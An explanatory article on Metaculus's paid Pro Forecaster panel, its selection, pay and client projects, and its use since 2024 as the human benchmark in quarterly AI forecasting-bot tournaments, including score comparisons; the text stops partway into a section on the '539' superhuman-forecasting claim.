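# Metaculus Pro Forecasters: the paid panel and its use as the human benchmark for AI forecasting

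## The paid panel from 2022: who the Pros are, how they are chosen and what they work on

The forecasting site Metaculus pays some of its users, called Pro Forecasters or Pros, to estimate the probability of future events and explain their reasoning. It chooses them for accuracy and clear written explanations, then assigns them to specific projects, some for outside clients and some for research. Since 2024, Metaculus has also used a team of ten Pros as the human benchmark for scoring AI forecasting bots.

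### How forecasting on Metaculus works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus, a public website where anyone can sign up and forecast. It isn't a prediction market, because users don't buy or sell anything. Staff write many of the questions, and users can propose others, which moderators check and edit before publication. Most importantly, people who disagree about the future should still be able to agree afterwards on what happened. "When will the United States collapse?" is too vague for that, but a question about the country's score in a named freedom index for 2050 is acceptable.

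The simplest questions have yes-or-no answers. Metaculus once asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021, and each forecaster gave a probability. The rate dropped below 5% before then, so the question resolved (was ruled) No. For questions about a quantity, such as the number of jobless claims in a given month, forecasters spread their probability over a range of values. Once a question resolves, everyone who took part gets a score, and scores on many questions add up to a track record. If Metaculus annuls a question, nobody gets a score for it.

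Metaculus combines these forecasts into the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If five users say 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 90%, the unweighted median is 20%, and it would stay at 20% if the user at 90% went up to 99%. Metaculus reports that the Community Prediction is often more accurate than any individual forecaster. This raises the question of why Metaculus pays a few people to forecast when the crowd does it for free.

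### The first panel

Some clients want to see the reasoning behind a forecast. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making fund tied to the crypto exchange FTX, funded Metaculus to forecast trends tracked by Our World in Data, a publisher of statistics on global development. For each question, forecasters had to predict the value of one measure, such as carbon dioxide emissions, in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. People are likely to suspect that a forecast for 2122 is made up. Metaculus noted that Our World in Data would want to know whether a forecast came from a calculation, a straight line drawn through past data or a hunch.

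Metaculus ran the questions in a public tournament and a private space. The public tournament had 30 questions and offered $20,000 in prizes for accuracy and comments. In the private space, nearly 20 Pros forecast and wrote commentary on 20 of the 30 questions, with at least ten Pros on each. The public questions drew 19 forecasters each on average, so the crowd in this project was not much bigger than the panel.

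The panel soon had about two dozen members, according to *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, a Federation of American Scientists interview from around early 2023 with one of the first Pros. Schoenegger had just defended a PhD in behavioural economics and experimental philosophy. He had made about 6,000 forecasts in a year and a half, sometimes, he said, at the expense of his studies. Metaculus noticed and invited him to join the Our World in Data project. Some of the other Pros were over 50 and had long careers in forecasting, while others had unrelated jobs.

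He built a very simple model, often just a base rate (how often this sort of thing happens), and based at most half of his final forecast on it. The rest came from reading. To forecast when Queen Elizabeth II's reign would end, he would start from life expectancy, adjust for her good health, then adjust again for any article that seemed credible. He also tried to enter all his forecasts on the first day of a tournament, before other people's could sway him.

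### Who gets in

Metaculus set five conditions for the 2022 panel. Pros needed scores in the top 2% of all users, forecasts on at least 75 questions that had since resolved, at least a year of forecasting experience, forecasts across several subjects, and a history of comments explaining their forecasts. The stated criteria have changed little. On its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of forecasts about AI and jobs that opened in 2026, Metaculus still asks for top scores on at least 75 scored questions and for clear, insightful comments.

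The current Pros far exceed that minimum. In July 2026 Metaculus wrote that every Pro had at least 176 resolved questions and that the median Pro had over 900. It estimates that every current Pro has ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the site and that the median Pro is close to the top 0.02%.

The 2% and 0.1% are probably shares of different totals, so the standard may not have become twenty times stricter. In the Our World in Data report, Metaculus put its full community at a little over 2,000 forecasters, which would make the top 2% about 40 people. Metaculus took about half that number. Ten people can all be in the top 0.1% only if the ranking includes at least 10,000 users. The Pros of 2026 may well be a more select group than those of 2022, but these figures aren't enough to tell by how much.

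Metaculus published the 2026 numbers during a dispute over whether its Pros should be called superforecasters. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had described them as "top professional superforecasters". Superforecaster is a trademark of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and certifies its own highly accurate forecasters. Warren Hatch objected on the company's behalf in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, writing that he respects the Pros' work but that they are not Superforecasters. Good Judgment trains its forecasters, has them work in teams, and considers people for certification only after they have answered at least 100 questions on its public site, Good Judgment Open.

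Metaculus also disputed a sharper claim, which it quoted from Hatch's article, that Pros are "whoever ran hottest last quarter". At least one version of the article lacks the phrase. Metaculus responded by citing the track records above and saying that it also puts its Pros in teams and aggregates their views.

Metaculus seems to be right on the narrow point. A record of 900 resolved questions can't come from one good quarter, and even the least experienced Pro is well past Good Judgment's threshold of 100. But question counts only measure participation, and the two sites ask different questions of different crowds, so the counts can't show which group is better.

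A stronger version of the criticism is that the very top of a list of thousands will include people who were lucky as well as people who were skilled, and the lucky ones will score worse later. A long record reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Testing for it requires the scores Pros earn after Metaculus picks them, which the July reply didn't include. Schoenegger had raised the same doubt about himself in the interview with the Federation of American Scientists. When asked about his 18-month record, he said nobody yet knew whether it predicted anything about the next 40 years.

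### Pay

Metaculus has not published what it pays its Pros or how many are currently on the panel. The public figures are for single projects, which have used between five and about twenty Pros. Schoenegger said the pay gives Pros an incentive to share what they find and write out their reasons, which he thought was the fun part. In a public tournament, he said, helping other forecasters conflicts with beating them, because a good argument posted in the comments helps rivals. Metaculus also has not published how it weighs written reasoning against accuracy when it pays Pros.

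The research organisation RAND ran a forecasting site whose own paid panel, also called Pro Forecasters, offers a rough comparison for pay. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* (2025), its Pros earned $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours of work, or $20 to $25 an hour. They had to update their forecasts at least every two weeks, write thoughtful rationales and cover questions that other users had neglected. Metaculus may pay much more or much less.

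RAND's programme chose its most accurate and engaged users as Pros, along with a few people with strong records on similar sites. It grew out of a site called Foretell, which had 50 paid Pros a year before Metaculus had any. Foretell's entry requirements were low. Pineda (2021) explained in *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* that the organisers looked for high scores on at least ten scored questions and kept some places for people who ranked highly on Metaculus or Good Judgment Open. Foretell then gave its Pros a course in probabilistic thinking. Its successor, INFER, later invited applications from people with experience in AI or synthetic biology, even if they had no record on the site (*2023 Pros Selections*). Metaculus names no such route for specialists. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed its site to new forecasts and left it up as an archive.

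### Whether a few good forecasters beat the crowd

A Metaculus employee tested whether a small group of top forecasters is more accurate than everyone together, using 1,033 yes/no Metaculus questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, the employee ranked users by their performance before the question opened, took the best 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 30, and calculated what the Community Prediction would have been with only their forecasts. The employee measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for something that does happen scores 0.04.

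The top forecasters nearly always did worse than the full crowd. A group of five did worse than all the remaining users. Groups of 20 or more beat the remaining users, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Removing the worst users also made the crowd slightly less accurate, which surprised the employee. The only method that mostly beat the Community Prediction was an algorithm that included everyone, gave more weight to users with good records and moved the result somewhat toward 0% or 100%.

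This counts against the idea that selecting the top scorers is enough. It is weaker evidence about the Pros, whom the employee did not study. The people in the test were volunteers who had forecast on a question, perhaps only once, perhaps months earlier. Scores covered the whole time each question was open, which gave a crowd of hundreds an advantage because someone was always updating. Pros are paid to work on the questions they are given and to revisit them. Metaculus has since compared Pros with the Community Prediction directly, in its tournaments for AI bots. The employee's test does suggest that a panel should be most useful on questions that few volunteers forecast.

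### From a client's problem to a forecast

Metaculus describes its work for clients as three steps. First, it talks to the client about what they need to know. Then they work together to break the problem into questions that can be resolved, or find suitable ones already on the site. Finally, Metaculus assembles a team of Pros, who deliver forecasts and reasoning on the client's timetable.

Its showcase project, with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is on respiratory disease. A public health agency wants to know how bad the winter will be and when hospitals will be busiest, but those questions are too vague to score. For the first season, Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2023/24* (2023) mainly asked for the level of hospital admissions every two weeks for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in infants and older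 people). It also asked how high each disease would peak and when. Metaculus hid the Community Prediction for three days after each launch. Eight Pros shared their forecasts and reasons with the other users. Those users could not win prizes because the National Science Foundation funded the project and federal rules forbade a prize pool.

CDC staff contributed their expertise, and Metaculus sent the agency monthly reports. The Pros also revised their forecasts during the project as avian influenza and measles came up.

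Five Pros took part in the agency's forecasts for the 2025/26 season. In the autumn, according to Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2025), forecasters expected all three diseases to peak in early January, with a 30% chance that influenza would peak in February or March. RSV peaked later than expected. In Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2026), published in mid-March, forecasters put its peak at about March 1, with roughly 3.5 weekly admissions per 100,000 people. RSV had not peaked after mid-January in the previous ten years, and even a good base rate will occasionally lead to a miss like this. The miss was made by the project's forecasters as a whole, not just the Pros.

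The Pros' measles forecasts came with reasoning that a probability alone would not have shown. With 1,281 US cases so far in 2026, they estimated 5,326 for the year and gave a 50% chance that the total would fall between 3,925 and 6,884. Only 5% of reported cases had led to a hospital stay, compared with 11% the year before. One forecaster pointed out that hospitals in South Carolina don't have to report measles admissions, so incomplete reporting might explain part of the drop. Forecasters expected the figure to rise to 9% as the disease reached other states. Metaculus used only the Pros' forecasts for measles and for the height of the COVID-19 peak because some of the public's entries were erroneous.

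### The work on AI

The Pros probably do more AI work than is public. Metaculus profiles three Pros for prospective clients, and all three have AI among their subjects. One of them, Peter Wildeford, co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Metaculus also once advertised for an in-house AI forecasting team whose duties would include coordinating with Pros. Apart from the bot tournaments, three AI projects have published forecasts and list the Pros as participants.

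The earliest is the Our World in Data project. Its questions for Pros covered the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system, annual investment in AI companies and the speed of the fastest supercomputer. The record holder in 2022, Frontier, ran at about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion operations a second. The Pros' commentary included a 20% chance of a machine about a thousand times faster by 2032, and a 75% chance of one about a million times faster by 2052. They expected the race in AI to attract funding, and worried that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. AI also came up in a question about the cost of sequencing a human genome in 2122, where the Pros were confident that artificial general intelligence would by then have existed for decades. Metaculus wrote its report on the project before even the 2023 answers were known, so the report has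 no scores.

The second project had the narrower aim of finding policies that would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The client was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Metaculus co-founder Aguirre also co-founded. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that Pros and subject experts met for two days. They worked in mixed teams with at least one Pro in each. An average of five or six people forecast each question, and Metaculus published only their combined medians, so the Pros' forecasts can't be separated from the experts'.

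Many of the questions were conditional. The participants gave a 90% chance that AI agents would improve themselves recursively, by rewriting the software around them, if governments did not restrict language models' access to their own programming interfaces. The figure was 67% with such restrictions, and 60% with export controls on powerful models as well. They gave the restrictions a 7% chance of being imposed by 2027. Metaculus took the gap between 90% and 67% as a sign that the policy could do a lot of good. That may be right, but the gap doesn't isolate the policy's effect, because a world in which governments have imposed such a rule by 2027 probably differs in other ways. For instance, something frightening may have happened first. The participants clearly considered this in another forecast, where they put the chance of limits on training computation by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI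 catastrophe came first and at 10% if not.

The group also gave an 80% chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030, but the definition included any disaster that drew a public statement of concern from a senior minister of one of five major powers. It gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity. Metaculus gave no outcomes with the report and warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative. At least one forecast can now be checked. The participants gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by 2027, and open models passed that level well before the deadline.

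The newest project is the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which Metaculus built with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation for people who plan education and employment policy. The hub draws on a public tournament that, by Metaculus' count, has 93 questions, such as how many software developers the US will employ in 2030 and 2035. Five Pros forecast alongside other users and must explain their forecasts, which is optional for everyone else.

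In the first round, according to Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, forecasters expected total US employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3%. They expected the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2% and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. The median forecast for total employment later changed to a 4% fall. These forecasts come from all participants, and the Hub does not show the Pros' forecasts separately.

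None of the main questions mentions AI, so a forecast of falling employment could reflect an expected recession. Metaculus quotes the Pros' written reasons to argue that it doesn't. One Pro wrote that if AI stopped getting much better, its effects would be "wide and shallow" and the labour market could absorb them. Another expected AI to destroy jobs faster than people find new uses for labour. A few selected quotations can't settle the matter, but Metaculus is working on a better test. It has also asked forecasters to predict employment if AI progress stalls, and if the economy keeps growing. If AI is the reason for the pessimism, most of it should disappear from the forecasts that assume AI progress stalls. Metaculus plans to publish that comparison, probably using only the Pros' forecasts so that every number comes from the same people. The Hub's earliest national employment forecasts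 are for 2027, so none of them has an outcome yet.

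## 2024: the Pros become the benchmark for AI bots

In 2024 Metaculus began paying ten Pros to forecast questions that it was also putting to AI bots. A bot is a program that uses one or more AI models to research a question and submit a forecast, with no human help on that question. The first tournament opened on 8 July and ended three months later. According to Metaculus' *Q3 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2024), it was the first of four quarterly contests, each with $30,000 in prizes. Anyone could build a bot or read the questions, but only bots could submit forecasts to the tournament. The Pros forecast their share of the questions in a private project.

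### Live questions and hidden forecasts

The quick way to test a forecasting bot is backtesting, which means giving it questions whose answers are already known and withholding later information. But that information can leak in through the AI model's training data or through a search that returns an article from after the event, making the bot look better at forecasting than it is. Metaculus avoided this by asking only about events that hadn't happened yet. Because it wrote new questions every quarter, developers also couldn't tune a bot to a fixed test.

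Live questions create a different problem because a bot could do very well by repeating the Community Prediction, without being able to reason. When Metaculus announced the winners for the fourth quarter of 2024, it noted that a Community Prediction would have come second in the bot contest.

Metaculus showed no Community Prediction on open bot questions and hid the Pros' forecasts. Some questions also appeared in the Quarterly Cup, a contest for human users, and Metaculus gave those to the bots before it revealed the human crowd's forecast. It also tried to avoid subjects where a bot could look up a good probability on another forecasting site or work one out from market prices.

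christian and Aldred (2024), in *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, set out the rules for the bots. They would get five to ten yes/no questions a day, each open for 24 hours, and only the forecast standing at the close would count. A forecast also needed a written rationale, which Metaculus didn't score. The questions were all yes/no because Metaculus wanted to test how well the bots reasoned, not whether they could handle its complicated interface for numerical forecasts. Instead of asking for a figure for US GDP, for example, Metaculus asked whether it would be above 2% and, separately, whether it would be above 4%.

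The Pros typically had one to three days for each question. The extra time was probably less of an advantage than it seems, since a bot can finish in minutes, but the Pros may sometimes have seen news that came out after the bots' deadline.

### From 55 bots to a single comparison

With 55 bots in the tournament, one of them could beat the Pros by luck, just as about three of 100 fair coins should land heads every time if each is flipped five times. For example, a provisional table from September 2024 ranked one of the Metac Bots first against the Pros but 40th among the bots. Metaculus runs these bots on a single simple prompt to compare AI models. The bot had lost 383 points on a question the Pros hadn't forecast, after giving a 1% chance to an awards result that then happened.

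Metaculus therefore decided to make just one main comparison. It first ranked the bots on questions that the Pros had not answered, favouring bots whose average score was reliably above zero over those with a high but erratic average. From the top ten, it formed a team of the size that gave the most accurate median forecast on those same questions. It then scored the team's median forecast against the median of the ten Pros on the questions that both sides had answered. Because the team was chosen on separate questions, a bot's luck on the Pros' questions could not affect whether it was selected.

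Metaculus published this plan before the tournament ended so that it couldn't pick the method that gave the result it liked best. The choice wasn't completely blind, however, because Metaculus already had results for 47 of the roughly 100 weighted questions it expected the bots and Pros to have in common.

The weights are there because some questions overlap. Metaculus had asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a type of mpox. If the disease spreads, many of the answers will be Yes, so 15 good forecasts may reflect only one good judgement. An independent question gets a weight of 1. In a group of N logically related questions, each one gets a weight of

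log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three related questions counted for 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, and a group of 64 counted as about six. Metaculus used its own judgement for questions that were similar but not logically related.

The last step is a weighted t-test, which shows whether the average score is further from zero than chance would easily explain. The test divides the average by its standard error, which is the weighted standard deviation divided by the square root of the total weight. Overlapping questions add less to the total weight, which makes the test harder to pass. Metaculus also tried bootstrapping, redrawing the questions at random many times and recalculating the result. The two methods mostly agreed, and Metaculus kept the t-test because it was more conservative.

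### The head-to-head score

Metaculus scores the two medians against each other with the head-to-head score. It uses the probability that each side gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability)

The score is zero if both sides gave the same probability and negative if the bots did worse. When a question resolves No, the formula uses the probabilities of No, so a forecast of 3% counts as 97%.

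For example, one question from the fourth quarter was whether the lowest temperature in Miami in December 2024 would be at least as high as the highest temperature in Anchorage, Alaska. The bot forecast 12% and the Pros 86%. The answer was Yes, so the bot scored 100 × ln(0.12/0.86), or −196.9.

The other was whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company by market value at the end of the year. The bot forecast 3% and the Pros 72%. The answer was No, so the bot scored 100 × ln(0.97/0.28), or +124.3. But the bot's comments show that it based its forecast on a market value of $1.2 trillion, when the actual value was $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure. If Nvidia had finished first, the bot would have scored −318. If the Pros' 72% was about right, a forecast of 3% should lose about 194 points on average.

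Molly and Liptay (2025), in *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, listed the five questions on which the bot did worst against the Pros. The bot had given each a probability of 23% or less, and all five resolved Yes. Molly and Liptay pointed out that if the bot's probabilities had been right, this would happen less than one time in a thousand.

The same calculation also works against the Pros, because any forecaster can look terrible when judged on their five worst results out of about a hundred. On the bot's five best questions, the Pros forecast between 62% and 91%, and all five resolved No. If the Pros' probabilities had been right and the questions were unrelated, the chance of all five resolving No would have been about one in 2,000.

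### The third quarter: a clear but imprecise lead

*Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, October 2024) was the first full comparison. The bot team's forecast was the median of the forecasts from nine of the 55 bots. On 113 weighted questions, the team's average score against the ten Pros was −11.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −21.8 to −0.7. If the two sides were equally good, a gap at least this big would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.036).

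Liptay illustrated the scale with a series of questions where the true probability is always 50%. One forecaster knows this and says 50% every time, while the other says either 28% or 72% at random. The second forecaster would average about −11.3. The interval is wide enough to include both a trivial lead for the Pros and one nearly twice the estimate.

The Pros' median also beat each of the 34 bots that had answered more than half of the shared questions, and 31 of those differences were statistically significant. Comparing a median with single bots weakens this evidence, because a median of ten people usually beats most of the ten, which gives the Pros an advantage unrelated to being human.

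### What the bots did worse

Liptay first looked at calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. When the bot team forecast 29%, the event happened only 12% of the time, so its forecasts were too high. The Pros were better calibrated. The highest fifth of their forecasts averaged 83%, and 72% of those events happened. The lowest fifth averaged 2%, and none of those events happened. The bots' bias would be easy to reduce, for instance by automatically lowering forecasts of 30% to 20%.

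A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. About a third of Metaculus questions resolve Yes, so someone who answered 33% to everything would be well calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which questions were more likely to resolve Yes. Discrimination measures how well forecasts do this, by subtracting the average forecast on questions that resolved No from the average forecast on questions that resolved Yes. Always answering 33% gives a discrimination of zero. The Pros scored 36 percentage points and the bot team scored 21.

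Liptay concluded that the bots know less than the Pros. That is probably right, but this measure also favors forecasts further from 50%. A forecaster who moved every forecast halfway towards 50% would halve the spread without knowing any less. The bots stayed closer to 50% than the Pros, who were willing to go below 2% and above 90%, so some of the 15-point difference may come from the bots' excess caution.

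The third test was scope sensitivity, which is whether forecasts change properly when the size of the thing in question changes. Metaculus asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies on 29 September 2024 would be:

- more than $1.5 trillion (A)
- more than $2 trillion (B)
- more than $1.5 trillion but no more than $2 trillion (C)

In some sets of three questions, A is true exactly when either B or C is true, and B and C can't both be true, so the probability of A must equal the probabilities of B and C added together. On these sets, the Pros' medians for B and C added up to 1.02 times their median for A. Each Pro was consistent individually, but medians of consistent forecasts don't always add up exactly. The bot team's ratio was 1.24, as if it had given A 50% and B and C a total of 62%. Most individual bots were considerably worse.

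Unlike the scores, the contradiction between these numbers is evidence that doesn't depend on outcomes, so bad luck can't explain it.

Many of the bots' other mistakes came from bad information. The Metac Bot running OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would stop being the Democratic candidate for vice president by 1 October. Its news sources hadn't made clear that Walz was already the candidate, so it misread the question. Metaculus thought supplying accurate news would be the easiest way to improve the bots.

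The choice of AI model also mattered a great deal. With the same prompt, the GPT-4o bot finished near the top of the bot tournament, while one running the older GPT-3.5 came last of 55 and did worse than if it had forecast 50% on every question. The GPT-4o bot's high finish surprised Metaculus because many competitors had built elaborate systems that passed a question through several prompts or AI agents.

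### The fourth quarter: ten Pros against one bot

For the fourth quarter, Metaculus asked 44 bots 402 questions and also put 122 of those to the Pros. Molly and Liptay followed the same procedure as before, but this time the best bot team had only one member, pgodzinai. Its forecasts on the bot-only questions scored 29.0, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. With the second-best bot added, the team's median forecast scored 28.4, and a team of ten scored 26.3. These differences are small, so the best team could easily have been larger if a few questions had resolved differently.

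While preparing this analysis, Molly and Liptay also found an error in the third-quarter calculations. With the error corrected, the best team would have had ten bots instead of nine. They wrote that the correction did not materially change the earlier results.

Phil Godzin, a software engineer, had built pgodzinai in under 40 hours. It ran GPT-4o three times and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, threw out the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. It drew on two news services, while many competitors used one. Godzin suspected that much of his success came from having the bot group related questions and forecast them together. This addressed an inconsistency Liptay had found in the third quarter, when some bots gave the possible answers to a single question probabilities that added up to more than 150%. Part of the advantage may have depended on the tournament's format,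 and Godzin thought he might lose it in early 2025, when Metaculus began asking numerical and multiple-choice questions directly.

Against the Pros, pgodzinai averaged −8.9 on 96 weighted questions, with a 95% interval from −18.8 to 1. The Pros were ahead again, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.079).

The Pros scored 44 points on discrimination and the bot scored 26. On questions that resolved Yes, the bot's average forecast was just 50%. Both sides were well calibrated this time, so excess caution no longer explains much of the difference. This makes it better evidence than the third-quarter figures that the Pros knew more. Molly and Liptay couldn't find a clear pattern in the bot's mistakes, but thought the Pros were generally better at finding information.

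### The argument over "Bots Are Closing the Gap"

Metaculus published the fourth-quarter analysis in February 2025 with the subtitle "Bots Are Closing The Gap", and some readers objected. One wanted the summary to focus on the size of the difference, because statistical significance depends heavily on the number of questions. Another had skimmed the line about the Pros being better "but not with statistical significance" and taken it to mean that bots were nearly as good. On rereading, this person realised that it didn't mean that, since a study with only one question would also have failed to find a significant difference. The same reader doubted that the results supported the title, because the improvement from −11.3 to −8.9 wasn't significant either.

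A member of the Metaculus team agreed that the title was "a bit dramatic" and accepted the point about effect size, but still found −8.9 impressive. The team member also conceded too much by describing the results of both quarters as null, since the Pros' lead in the third quarter was significant.

The readers were right. The improvement was 2.4 points, and the two published intervals imply a 95% interval for that change of roughly −12 to +17, so the bots could have been catching up quickly or falling well behind. Combining the two quarters gives an average of about −10, with an interval from roughly −17 to −3. That is stronger evidence of a Pro lead than either quarter provides alone, even though the second quarter's result fell just short of statistical significance.

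A different outcome on the Nvidia question alone would have erased the improvement. If Nvidia had finished the year as the most valuable company, the bot's average would have been about −13.5 with the question at full weight, and the gap would have appeared to widen. At half weight, the average would have been −11.2, almost the same as in the third quarter.

Harder questions could also have narrowed the gap. Metaculus deliberately asked more uncertain questions in the fourth quarter, and the best bot team's score on the bot-only questions fell from 62 to 29. Molly and Liptay argued that scores comparing forecasters with each other are relatively unaffected by difficulty. But if every question were a coin toss, the Pros' extra knowledge would not help them and the gap would be zero. The bots also showed no sign of catching up on discrimination, where the Pros' lead grew from 15 points to 18.

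There was better evidence that the bots themselves were improving. In the fourth quarter, Metaculus ran four Metac Bots with the same prompt, and the one using OpenAI's newer o1-preview did best, averaging 6.6 points relative to the other bots. The GPT-4o bot dropped from 4th place in the third quarter to 17th in the fourth (Wilson and Bash, 2025, *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*), even though Metaculus believed it had given the bot a better news source, so the other bots had probably improved. That doesn't show that they were gaining on the Pros, who may have been improving too.

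From the start, Metaculus expected the gap to close. In June 2024, before the first tournament had begun, christian and Aldred wrote that it was narrowing. A year later, Wilson and Bash wrote more cautiously that the bots' true score might have been around −10 all along. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had almost closed, but only after the bots had done worse in both of the next two comparisons.

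## 2025: the Pros keep their lead while others claim superhuman AI forecasting

The 2024 bot tournaments used only yes/no questions. In the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which together made up 43% of the new tournament. On a multiple-choice question, a bot had to divide 100% probability among the listed answers.

Metaculus also simplified how it picked the bot team. In 2024 the team's size had varied, down to a single bot in the fourth quarter. Now the team was always the ten bots with the highest total spot peer score on questions the Pros hadn't answered. A spot peer score compares a forecaster with all the other participants at one moment (here, when the question closed), and the average is zero. Because Metaculus added up the scores instead of averaging them, a bot was unlikely to make the team by getting lucky on a few questions. Wilson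 and Bash wrote that they chose this rule before they knew the results.

In the first quarter, staff still chose the Pros' questions by hand, picking 100 of the tournament's 424 to cover varied themes and avoid questions whose answers were likely to be correlated. Random sampling began in the second quarter, with a few constraints to space out the Pros' schedule. Metaculus had deliberately made its questions harder in late 2024, so the choice of questions may have affected the gap between the Pros and AI. Random sampling at least made the Pros' questions typical of the tournament.

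### Two clear wins for the Pros

On 96 shared questions in the first quarter, the bot team averaged a score of −17.7 against the ten Pros, with a 95% interval from −28.3 to −7.0. For the second quarter, Metaculus reported −20.03 on 93 questions, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41 (p = 0.00001). A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about four-fifths of the probability the Pros did.

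Metaculus also scored everyone individually on the shared questions. In both quarters the ten Pros took the top ten places by total score, and a Metac Bot came 11th. This is better evidence than the 2024 comparison between the Pros' median and single bots, because it compares one forecaster with another. However, in the second quarter the Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, so they weren't working alone. Wilson and Bash added that, on the first quarter's yes/no questions alone, one bot would have come sixth.

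More spending could have produced a stronger bot team. Five of its ten members in the first quarter and three in the second were Metaculus's own simple Metac Bots. Most competitors avoided the best model in each tournament, first OpenAI's o1 and then o3, because of the cost. Hobbyists and students built the second quarter's three best bots other than Metaculus's own.

The bots did worst on multiple-choice questions in both quarters:

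| Question type | First quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −9.8 (48 questions) | −14.8 (55 questions) |
| Numeric | −8.7 (20 questions) | −23.2 (21 questions) |
| Multiple choice | −37.5 (24 questions) | −32.9 (17 questions) |
| All | −17.7 (96 questions) | −20.0 (93 questions) |

The published breakdown for the first quarter covers only 92 of the 96 questions, and the samples for each type are small.

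### Why the gap grew

The new question types explain nearly all of the change in the first quarter, when the bots scored −9.8 on yes/no questions, about the same as in 2024. The new types explain only about half of the change in the second quarter, when the bots' yes/no score also fell, to −14.8.

Some of the bots' trouble with the new formats came from software errors. One developer's biggest loss came from an error in handling millions on a numeric question. Another reported that about 30% of individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions. A bug in code shared by many entrants forced Metaculus to relaunch eight multiple-choice questions. But Metaculus's system also rejected numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range, which spared the bots their worst scores.

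Chance could account for much of the rest. Metaculus noted that the bots' true score might have been around −15 all along. Pooling the four published results gives about −15, and all four intervals include that number. The two results from 2024 average about −10 and the two from 2025 about −19. The 95% interval for that nine-point change runs from roughly −19 to +1, so it is not quite statistically significant, even before allowing for the new question types.

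Bots had 24 hours to answer each question in 2024, one hour in early 2025 and two hours after that, while the Pros had two days. The extra time gave the Pros more chance to see late news, though it probably mattered on only a few questions.

Metaculus also suspected that the Pros had improved, since they had been practising as a team and had better AI tools for their research. The Pros it asked said that learning to work together and borrowing each other's forecasting patterns had helped more than the AI tools. That is plausible, but people aren't always good judges of what makes them more accurate, and Metaculus had no measurement to support the Pros' explanation.

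Because the Pros use AI, the benchmark is people with AI tools, not people alone. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant running GPT-4 Turbo improved human accuracy by 24% to 28%. Those participants weren't Pros, who may have less to gain. But if AI helps the Pros, a better model can improve both their forecasts and the AI forecasts they are compared with, leaving the gap unchanged.

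Some evidence suggests that the bots were improving too. Metaculus kept running its GPT-4o bot with nearly the same prompt, so its rank gives a rough idea of how good its competitors were. The bot slipped from 4th to 17th place during 2024, then came 44th of 45 in the first quarter of 2025 and 82nd of 96 in the second. Relative to the size of the field, however, the second-quarter result was slightly better than the first.

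Metaculus listed several reasons for caution. Ranks depend on how many bots join late or drop out. OpenAI changed GPT-4o during the year, and Metaculus changed the bot's news source and made small changes to its prompt. A similar bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not decline steadily, going from 13th of 55 to 42nd of 44, then 34th of 45 and 54th of 96. Metaculus concluded that there was weak evidence of progress on yes/no questions. That seems right, and the gap between bots and Pros could still have widened if the Pros were improving too.

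### The bots against the public crowd

In the first quarter, Metaculus also compared a team of ten bots with the human crowd on 27 questions from the Quarterly Cup. Wilson and Bash used every participant's last forecast before Metaculus revealed the Community Prediction, without the usual extra weight for recent forecasts. The crowd won by 4.8 points. It had three to seven days for each question, and the scores were too irregular for a confidence interval, so Wilson and Bash called the result a weak indication.

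A Metac Bot running o1 also entered the Cup directly and came 25th of 617. It did much better than the crowd on a question about how well Metaculus's own bots would rank, and would have come 34th without that question. The Community Prediction came third. Bots that answer every question and update regularly have an advantage in a contest like this, because many human participants answer only a few.

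The crowd's lead of 4.8 points is much smaller than the Pros' lead of 17.7. The questions were different and 27 is a small sample, but this fits with the Pros being a harder benchmark than the public. The difference matters because the best-known claim of superhuman forecasting used the public as its benchmark.

### The "539" claim

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, or 539, on 9 September 2024, while Metaculus's first bot tournament was still running. The bot used GPT-4o to search for articles, list reasons for and against an event, and settle on a probability. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) backtested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions and reported 87.7% accuracy (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

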